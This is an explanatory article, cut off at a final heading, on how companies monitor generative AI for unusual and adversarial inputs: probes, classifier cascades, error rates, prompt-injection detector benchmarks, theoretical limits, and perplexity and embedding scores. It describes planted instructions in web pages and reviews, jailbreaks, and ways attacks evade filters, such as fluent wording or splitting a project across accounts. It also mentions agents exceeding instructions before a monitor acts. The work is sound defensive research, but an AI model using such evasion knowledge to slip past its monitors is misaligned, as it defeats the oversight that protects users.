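# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs to deployed generative AI

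## Unusual inputs, adversarial inputs and the monitors that flag them

Companies that run generative AI models, such as chatbots, coding agents and image generators, usually run monitors alongside them. A monitor is a program, often a smaller AI model, that scores live traffic and flags a small part of it. Monitors are needed because developers can train and test a model only on examples they have or can think of. After release, the model also receives languages and file formats that were rare in its training data, odd mixtures of tasks, and prompts written to make it misbehave. Monitoring a public chatbot requires knowledge from both machine-learning researchers, who have long studied how to recognise data unlike a model's training data, and security researchers, who have studied attacks.

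An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data developers used to build a model or a detector. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper about detecting such inputs to language models, gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a model that summarises news articles. Nobody is trying to trick the model, but it may respond with unwarranted confidence and produce a summary full of errors.

An adversarial input is one that somebody crafts to make a model misbehave, such as a prompt that gets a poem out of a railway chatbot meant to discuss only train times. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that seeks help the developer trained the model to refuse. A mild example is a pupil posing as the teacher to get final answers from a homework tutor. In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in third-party text, such as a document, web page or tool result, that the model reads during a task. For example,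 a recipe page might contain a line in white letters on a white background instructing any AI system to end its summary with the words "rubber duck". The user who requests the summary has done nothing unusual and cannot see the line. Terminology varies, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions.

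### Unusual and harmful are different properties

An input can be unusual or adversarial without being both, though some sources link the two properties. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trust The Typical*, holding that adversarial prompts are OOD "by definition" because they must depart from natural language to work. If that were so, a company would need little more than a good measure of how unusual an input is.

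| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A request to shorten a cover letter | A plainly worded request for a letter that tricks pensioners into sending money |
| **Unusual** | A question about goat feed, in Swahili | A jailbreak in scrambled text |

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and ran several monitors on them. They had set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. A safety classifier alone flagged none of the translations, but when they added a score for how far a conversation lay from the training data, the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. If every flag led to a block, the service would be almost unusable for Swahili speakers.

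Some adversarial inputs look much like ordinary ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's monitors for requests that would help a cyberattack. The researchers chose this field partly because it is hard, since harmful prompts closely resemble defensive security requests, which are common and valuable, and look somewhat like everyday coding requests. A fraudulent letter to pensioners likewise reads much like any other letter. The claim that attacks are OOD by definition is true of scrambled text but false of a request whose only abnormal feature is its purpose. Unlike accidental unusual inputs, attacks can also be deliberately reworded to look more ordinary when a first attempt fails.

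### Where a detector can sit

Suppose a system administrator pastes two hundred lines of server log into a chatbot, adds a link to a forum thread and asks why the machine keeps restarting. The company running the chatbot can place a detector at several points in the processing of this request.

A monitor can check the input first. A classifier can score the prompt before the model generates any text, so the system can block an openly harmful request at that point. A forum thread also becomes input once the model fetches it, so a detector that scores only what the user typed will miss an instruction hidden in the thread.

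As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It adds very little computation because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the model has to compute the activations anyway. OpenAI uses detectors of this kind on GPT-6 Astra for its higher-risk cases. When the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the response or lets it continue. The user might notice a short delay.

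A language model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a detector can score the response as it grows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at Anthropic that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and response together in batches of tokens. The previous system scored prompts and responses separately, and attackers had found exchanges in which each looked harmless on its own. Red-teamers, who try to defeat a safeguard in order to test it, found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The newer system's rate is roughly half the older one's, but two cases are too few to make that figure precise.

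OpenAI scans messages in all Astra conversations with a two-stage cascade. The first stage, a detector that uses little compute, checks only whether each message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides whether the response breaks the rules and blocks it if so. The first stage could easily flag a server log that the second then allows.

The last source of evidence is the account's history. Twenty questions in a week about restarting servers, each about a different company's machines, might be suspicious even if one such question would not be. OpenAI warns that somebody can spread a harmful project over several conversations, or even several accounts, so that each step looks acceptable on its own. A detector that sees only one exchange cannot detect this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that accounts the company rates as higher risk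 get stricter refusals from the model and monitors that see more of their activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) similarly lists retrospective analysis of misuse patterns among the company's defences.

At each of these points the detector only produces a number, so something else has to stop the response in time. OpenAI also runs a monitor for agents that exceed their instructions. It works alongside the agent and can pause it, but the company acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

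### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The number is a score, and more suspicious inputs get higher scores. Some detectors estimate the probability that an exchange is unsafe, while others produce an anomaly score, which rises the more an input differs from the examples the developer used to build the detector (the reference set). The detector raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. The following example uses ten imaginary inputs to a general-purpose chatbot and a threshold of 50.

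| Input | In truth | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in scrambled text | Bad | 93 | Yes |
| Question about goat feed, in Swahili | Harmless | 77 | Yes |
| Web page with a hidden instruction | Bad | 68 | Yes |
| Server log with a question | Harmless | 61 | Yes |
| Jailbreak in the form of a role-play | Bad | 55 | Yes |
| Recipe to convert to metric units | Harmless | 30 | No |
| Cover letter to shorten | Harmless | 22 | No |
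| Plain request for a fraudulent letter | Bad | 18 | No |
| Spreadsheet formula to fix | Harmless | 12 | No |
| Thank-you note to write | Harmless | 5 | No |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad inputs that raise an alarm, which is three of four (75%) in this table. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, here two of six (33%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here three of five (60%). Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is bad. The base rate is four in ten in this table but far lower in live use.

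With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more bad inputs. At 80, it correctly flags one input and nothing else, and recall drops to 25%. At 15, it catches all four bad inputs but also flags four of the six harmless ones.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random harmless one. The table's four bad inputs and six harmless ones form 24 pairs. The scrambled jailbreak outscores all six harmless inputs, the web page five, the role-play four and the fraud request two, so AUROC is 17/24, or 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

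Researchers who want a single operating point fix one error rate and report the other, and the choice can change how good a detector appears. Feng and colleagues allow false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations and report recall, whereas Ganguly and colleagues require 95% recall and report the false-positive rate. On the ten inputs above, the first rule allows no false alarms and gives a recall of 25%, while the second requires catching all four positives and gives a false-positive rate of 67%.

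A company makes the same choice when it runs a live service for customers. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on its Fable 5 model to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably benign, a band that *Redeploying Fable 5* calls the "safety margin". It went further in biology, blocking almost all queries at launch and expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse there could be catastrophic. Nobody has labelled each input in live traffic good or bad, so a company can directly measure only the flag rate, the share of all traffic that raises an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system, measured on production traffic while the system blocked nothing. If bad inputs are rare, that figure is roughly a ceiling on the false-positive rate, but it gives no information about recall.

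### From image classifiers to language models

Much of this vocabulary became standard through work on classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed list of labels. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured a classifier's confidence with a very simple score, the highest probability it gives to any label, max *p*(label | input). They treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

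A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which was badly misleading at face value. Real digits tended to score even higher, so confidence was still useful for ranking inputs, with an AUROC of 90% in that test. The method did worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. With a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, confidence separated newspaper from weblog sentences with an AUROC of only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also argued against judging detectors by plain accuracy, since a detector that never raises an alarm is highly accurate whenever bad inputs are rare. They left adversarial examples to a separate paper.

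This older literature often counts normal inputs as the "positives", which can mislead readers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports cutting the false-positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, where a false positive is an unfamiliar image accepted as normal.

Instead of relying on confidence, a developer can train a generative model on normal data and reject inputs to which it assigns low probability, but this can fail because the model may assign higher probability to unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. Bits per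 dimension is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

The result appeared in three families of generative model and with several pairs of data sets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and models trained on celebrity faces or on the broad ImageNet collection gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. For one restricted type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the averages and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based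 OOD Detection* (2021) describes the pattern more loosely, as a paradox that arises particularly when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offered an explanation based on typical sets. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads. But a hundred tosses will usually give about sixty heads, because far more sequences have about that many. The outcomes that actually turn up form the "typical set", which need not include the most probable one. The paper's test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the range of likelihoods on familiar data, and flags values that are unusually high as well as unusually low. It caught the unfamiliar data in several of the hard cases from the year before. The same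 caution applies to text, where perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is used in place of likelihood. A text can have low perplexity and still be nothing like normal traffic.

The confidence score also became harder to apply when researchers turned to language models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe familiar data as data from the same categories as the training set. That definition suits an animal classifier that receives a picture of a truck, but a chatbot has no list of categories. *AP-OOD* notes that many existing detectors assume a classifier, while a language model ordinarily has no component that assigns labels. A recipe is OOD for a news summariser but routine for a general assistant, so somebody has to decide what counts as familiar. Language models are now also used as detectors, which Xu and Ding (2025),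 in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard as a significant shift in the field.

Generation brings other difficulties that classification mostly lacks. Inputs can be of any length, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Outputs run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a monitor can stop a harmful answer only by acting before it is complete. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifier on labels for whole exchanges, but once deployed it has to classify a response partway through, when a harmful response may still be identical to a harmless one. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs, and a jailbreak might fail nine times and work on the tenth. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025),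 which deals with false statements by models, notes that this randomness makes it hard to attach a definite label to an input at all.

### Learning what is normal and learning what is bad

Detectors also differ in their training data. Anomaly detection uses only normal examples and flags departures from them. Supervised detection uses both harmless examples and examples that people or other models have labelled as bad, and flags whatever resembles the bad ones. Feng and colleagues describe the supervised detector as answering "is this safe?" and the anomaly detector as answering "is this something I've seen before?" Terminology varies. Lu and colleagues reserve "anomaly detection" for methods that train on normal samples without detailed labels, and treat OOD detection as a related task that involves labelled categories. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and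 colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for text partly by whether the developer has any OOD examples to train on, which is the distinction that matters most for a monitor.

Anomaly detection is useful because nobody can collect every kind of bad input in advance. Ganguly and colleagues trained a detector only on about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. It turns each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together) and flags prompts that fall outside the region the training prompts occupy. At 95% recall on OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, its false-positive rate was 2.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best competing system. This comparison somewhat overstates the detector's advantage, because the harmless test prompts came from the same instruction collections as the training data and the harmful ones came from social media.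 A detector could therefore do well by telling posts from instructions, whatever their content.

Supervised detectors have the reverse weakness, in that they can miss attacks of a kind absent from their training data. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a guard model, a separate model trained to tell safe from unsafe exchanges, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind in its training data, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 46.3% of jailbreaks, which the researchers had kept out of that data. It handled harmless Swahili well, where the anomaly score failed badly. An anomaly detector has little basis for flagging a request for a fraudulent letter that looks like any other letter request.

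The safeguards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe are mostly supervised, but they also use knowledge of normal traffic. Cunningham and colleagues trained their first exchange classifier on synthetic examples, then set its threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot. Feng and colleagues combine supervised classification with anomaly detection more directly, by adding an anomaly score to the guard model's own score. Both methods require a sample of normal traffic, and the alarms a company gets depend on what it includes in that sample.

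## Choosing what to watch and what counts as normal

Before a company can score anything, it has to decide what text the detector receives and which examples count as normal. Both decisions limit what the detector can catch, however good its scoring method is.

### What to scan

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a quiet hotel in Porto. The agent searches a booking site, reads the reviews and recommends a hotel. Somebody has planted an instruction in one review for AI systems to recommend the Hotel Aurora, whatever the user wants.

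Scanning only the user's prompt cannot catch this. Prompt scanning works for openly harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether the model would have complied, so an attempt that would fail can raise the same alarm as one that would succeed.

If the detector scans the tool results, its input includes the planted sentence. But harmless pages also contain instructions, and recipes and help pages consist mostly of them. The detector has to distinguish instructions meant for a human reader from instructions meant to divert the agent, and this distinction can depend on what the user asked for.

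The response in this case is a recommendation for the Hotel Aurora, which looks like any other recommendation. Responses are more informative when the harm is in the text itself. If a scrambled jailbreak produces a fraudulent letter in plain English, the letter is easier to recognise than the prompt. A detector with access to the whole exchange and the tool results can compare what the user wanted with what the agent read and did. This option covers the most information but also requires the most processing, since an agent may read hundreds of pages for one task.

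A company can also log data that it doesn't scan. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends recording the model's tool calls and the retrieved passages it read for each request. An investigator can then trace an injection to the document that contained it and the edit that put it there. OWASP advises storing identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of the text) instead of the passages, because logged passages could leak private data.

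### How injection detectors perform on tool results

Tool results are often lists, tables and database records, and many detectors have had little training on such text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two collections of simulated agent tasks that come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the results, which were harmless by construction. He then planted instructions in the underlying data, ran the calls again and labelled any result that differed from the clean version as injected.

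At their default thresholds, the detectors had false-positive rates between 0% and 93.1% on the harmless results. The table shows five of the detectors, and its last three columns give recall with the threshold reset to allow 1% false positives. BIPIA is an older benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
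|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

In one false alarm, PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool results. AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 results each, so ProtectAI v2, with a 30% false-positive rate per result, wrongly blocks 69% of tasks. Tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem, since the same detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails.

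PIGuard's results show that the form of the training data matters. Its training set includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and it does very well on BIPIA. It also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results that contained an attack from its training set and 55.8% of those that contained a new one, so training on an attack's wording did not help it detect that attack inside a tool result. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched Horizon-Labs' main sources of such data for text copied from the three benchmarks and found none.

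These recall figures are probably optimistic. Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same harmless data he used for testing, and the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the detector. On BIPIA, no detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. *WAInjectBench* (2025) similarly found that detectors for web-browsing agents generally caught explicit instructions but often missed injections that contained none.

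Specialised training can also increase false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless inputs that touch on security. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of these inputs, compared with 15% and 18% for two general safety classifiers. However, the general classifiers caught far fewer attacks.

### Whose traffic counts as normal

An anomaly score also needs a reference set. One option is a curated collection of safe prompts, such as the public ones Ganguly and colleagues used. The company knows roughly what is in it, but it may contain few server logs, typing errors or half-finished thoughts, so real users' prompts can look unusual by comparison. The scoring method also affects how much this matters. Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, trained only on safe English text, worked in more than 14 languages, whereas harmless translations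 received highly anomalous scores in the Swahili experiment.

A sample of all live traffic is closer to real use, but it includes attacks. Lu and colleagues call this setting outlier detection because the unusual items are already in the data. A rare attack can still stand out from such a sample, but the detector learns to treat an attack as normal when thousands of people have copied it from a forum.

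A company whose product does one job can use examples of that job to define normal input. *PVDetector* (2026) does this for single-purpose agents. The researchers generated 500 queries within each agent's task, discarded those the agent did not accept, and treated the rest as normal, harmless use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter fitted to the queries of Transurban, a toll-road company. Because Transurban's users typically write short queries, the developers removed every prompt of 100 characters or more from a public data set. They counted all the remaining prompts, 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe, as in-distribution. "Normal" therefore meant ordinary language, harmful or not, and the anomaly score was used only to find prompts that disguise a request.

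The reference set can also be a single account's past use. If a customer who has only ever asked about spreadsheets requests code for scanning networks, the change might deserve a look, even if the request is common across the service. But a new account has no history, and if someone misuses the service from the first day, misuse will look normal for that account.

A narrow product, such as a bank's help bot, is easier to monitor than a general assistant. The bank's customers ask about lost cards, fees and opening hours, and a few thousand past messages might cover most of what they need. A request for a poem about otters is plainly OOD, and if the detector flags a message by mistake, the bot can show its usual menu with little harm done. A general assistant gets legitimate requests for poems, help with server logs and advice on goat feed every day. Its developers can add such examples to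 the reference set to reduce false alarms, but each addition also widens the range of harmful inputs that look familiar.

On-topic fraud is a problem even for the bank's bot. A thief who wants to change the phone number on someone else's account can send exactly the message the real customer would send.

### The limit that overlap imposes

The thief's message is a case of overlap, in which safe and harmful inputs look the same to the detector. Statisticians measure how far two distributions differ by their total variation distance. Let S be the distribution of safe inputs and H the distribution of harmful ones. The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that S and H give to the same set of inputs, A:

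TV(H, S) = max over all sets A of |H(A) − S(A)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input. A detector with a threshold picks out one particular set, namely the inputs that raise an alarm. Its true-positive rate is H(A) for that set and its false-positive rate is S(A), and the gap between them cannot be larger than the largest gap over all sets. Therefore:

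true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(H, S)

If the total variation (TV) distance is 0.3, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 31% of harmful inputs. More computing power or training data cannot raise that limit. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives a matching limit on AUROC, ½ + TV − ½TV², which is 75.5% here.

The best achievable recall may be much lower than 31%. In this imaginary example, the detector can tell only how a message is worded.

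| Wording | Share of safe messages | Share of harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 50% |
| Role-play | 15% | 25% |
| Scrambled or encoded | 5% | 25% |

The distance is again 0.3, because role-play and scrambled text together make up 50% of harmful messages and 20% of safe ones. A detector that flags both reaches the limit, but with a 20% false-positive rate. To lower that rate to 1%, it could flag only one in five of the scrambled messages, and would catch just 5% of the harmful ones.

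By the same inequality, a detector's performance also sets a minimum for the distance. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate, so the distance between harmless and injected results in that test must be about 0.81 or more. PIGuard's 2.1% on the same data was therefore a failure of the detector and can't be explained by overlap between harmless and injected results.

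The distance depends on what the detector receives, so a company can raise the limit by changing what it scans. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* considers systems in which each of several AI agents handles a harmless-looking fragment of something harmful. The small distance between fragments limits a monitor that receives them one at a time, but not one that receives the assembled whole.

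Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied a related problem in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs for several tasks, including the arcade game Seaquest, along with checks meant to detect when a program stopped working. After the researchers changed the game's rules, the checks missed 52% of the failures. Adding checks on 32 randomly chosen relations among the recorded variables cut the misses to about 4% without changing the programs. A broader monitor, built from records of normal runs, missed 5%, but it also raised alarms in 69% of the cases where the rules had changed and the program still worked.

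Collecting more messages from the same source also helps. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper about recognising AI-written essays, cites a result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows as 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. That is on the order of 11 samples when δ is 0.3, and more than a thousand when δ is 0.03. An account's messages are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much history a monitor might need.

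### What a detector can learn from normal examples alone

The total variation limit applies to every detector, including one trained on labelled attacks. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a harder task, in which the developer has only normal examples. They call detection learnable if one algorithm works for every pairing of normal and OOD data in a given family, meaning that as the number of examples grows, its error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve for that pairing.

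If the family includes all possible pairings, no algorithm succeeds, partly because normal and OOD inputs can overlap. The best detector accepts practically all normal inputs when OOD inputs are extremely rare, and rejects practically all OOD inputs when nearly all traffic is OOD. No single detector can do both if some inputs could come from either source, and normal examples contain no information about how common OOD inputs will be. The proof assumes that the model type can reduce either error rate to zero if the other is ignored. This is a weak condition, since a detector can always accept everything or reject everything. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

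Even without the overlap, learning to detect OOD inputs can still fail, whatever type of model the developer uses, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Infinitely many normal distributions fit any finite set of examples, so the examples don't determine which of the spaces between them are also normal. If a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all such cases. When α is 1%, this limit is 0.99%, barely below the 1% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

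Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions. If every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a normal example will never accept an OOD input. Its false alarms decline as the examples fill in the normal region, and if that region has a known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough. They also prove that detection is learnable without a fixed gap if normal and OOD data do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. Fang and colleagues show that it is also learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, the two kinds of data do not overlap and the model is large enough. They regard a gap as realistic for images that differ in both content and style, such as handwritten digits and photographs.

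A bank's help bot comes fairly close to having such a gap, at least for off-topic requests. A general assistant does not, because fraudulent letters resemble honest ones and the same prompt can come from a debt collector or a scammer. The number of possible prompts is finite because every model has a maximum input length, but it is far too large for that condition to help in practice.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. But these theorems cover the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are easier than that. Developers of a general assistant can reasonably use an anomaly score to find scrambled text. To catch a swindler, they need labelled examples of fraud or evidence from outside the prompt, such as the account's other requests.

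## Scoring text by perplexity and embedding distance

Perplexity and embedding distance both serve as anomaly scores. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and it is high for scrambled text. Embedding distance measures how far a prompt lies from the examples in the reference set, and is meant to capture meaning instead of wording.

### Perplexity and the need for windows

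A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that actually follows had probability *p*, it adds −ln *p* to the text's total surprise, in units called nats. A token with a 5% chance adds about 3 nats, and one with a chance of 1 in 8,100 adds 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average over all *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

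A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Suppose a request has 100 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, and an attacker appends 20 strange ones at 9 nats each.

| Text | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 3.00 | 20 |
| 100 ordinary and 20 strange tokens | 4.00 | 55 |
| 980 ordinary and 20 strange tokens | 3.12 | 23 |
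| The 20 strange tokens alone | 9.00 | 8,100 |

The strange tokens nearly triple the perplexity of the short prompt but barely change the perplexity of the 1,000-token prompt. A windowed filter therefore computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest value as its score. Even if a 20-token window contains only ten of the strange tokens, it averages 6 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 400.

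The drawback is that each window adds another chance of a false alarm. A 1,000-token prompt contains 100 non-overlapping ten-token windows. If one harmless window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, and the windows are independent, about 10% of harmless prompts of that length raise an alarm. A surname, a part number or a sudden change of subject can also push a short window over the threshold. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (2025) describes a detector that scores single tokens but takes their neighbours into account, which can help distinguish one odd word from a run of them.

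### The first perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers published a program that searches for a string of tokens that will make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings looked like gibberish, so perplexity was an obvious defence. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts containing such strings and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

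However, some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they used for comparison scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring prompts were typically single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Length helps because the attacks add gibberish to a complete request, which makes them longer than many of the harmless prompts with high perplexity. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks. It caught none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of regular text.

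*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) compared a perplexity filter applied to the whole prompt with one applied to ten-token windows. Each filter's threshold was the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filters let all those requests through and could flag them only when strings were added. Across five models, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of the gibberish attacks and the windowed filter missed none.

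The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. For one of the five models, the windowed rate was 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to lose one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

When Jain and colleagues made attacks that also aimed for low perplexity, nearly all passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but these attacks worked no better than a plain harmful request. The researchers took this as a sign that attackers might struggle to make prompts both fluent and effective, at least with the search programs of the time.

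### Perplexity filters in 2026

Attackers can evade perplexity filters by using fluent sentences. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with and without a windowed perplexity filter set to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. The filter cut the success rate of gibberish attacks from 32% to zero, but cut that of fluent attacks only from 74% to 72%.

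Many attackers don't need a search program. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models. Nobody had adapted these prompts to evade a filter. A perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, including 346 successful jailbreaks.

It is possible to get more information from the same token probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it appears. They take a baseline from the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions at the start of a conversation. For each of the user's tokens they compute Z, the distance of its entropy above the baseline in units of normal variation, and add it to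 a running total that cannot fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

In ordinary text, entropy goes above and below the baseline, so the running total of the differences keeps returning to zero. If 20 tokens in a row are each 0.5 above the baseline, the total reaches 10, although no single token stands out. The last point where the total was zero is also an estimate of where the added text begins.

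Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared an entropy detector with perplexity filters on 1,012 attacks from five search programs, several of which aim for fluent text. They chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks, to remove the difference that a whole-prompt filter relies on. On one of the six models they tested, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing, while the entropy detector had 88%. They also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which was 74% for the best windowed filter and 82% for the entropy detector. The baseline for these scores is high, because flagging every prompt in this evenly split test would give an F1 of 67%. The entropy detector also depends on a change partway through the prompt, so it has little to detect in a jailbreak that is one continuous story.

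In 2026, a windowed perplexity filter is therefore a check for gibberish that takes little compute, and a company cannot rely on it to find jailbreaks in general. It may still be worth running, alone or alongside a guard model, because a program can generate thousands of gibberish attacks.

### Distance between embeddings

Two requests can share hardly any words and still ask for the same thing. "Shorten this cover letter" and "trim my job application to one page" are an example. An encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings, should place them close together. To score a new prompt, the detector can find its *k* nearest neighbours in the reference set and use the distance to the *k*-th one. If all embeddings have length one, the distance follows from the cosine of the angle between them:

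distance² = 2 × (1 − cosine)

A cosine of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.63, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.18.

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested common OOD detectors on LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that a simple cosine distance worked best. They attribute this to the models' embeddings being spread evenly in all directions. Embeddings from smaller, older models such as BERT lack this even spread, which makes cosine distance less informative.

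The same distance can be unusual in one part of the reference set and normal in another, though. If the set contains thousands of closely packed recipe requests and a handful of scattered questions about goats, a gap that would be odd between recipe requests is normal between goat questions. A single distance threshold will therefore suit one group better than the other.

### How Trust The Typical works

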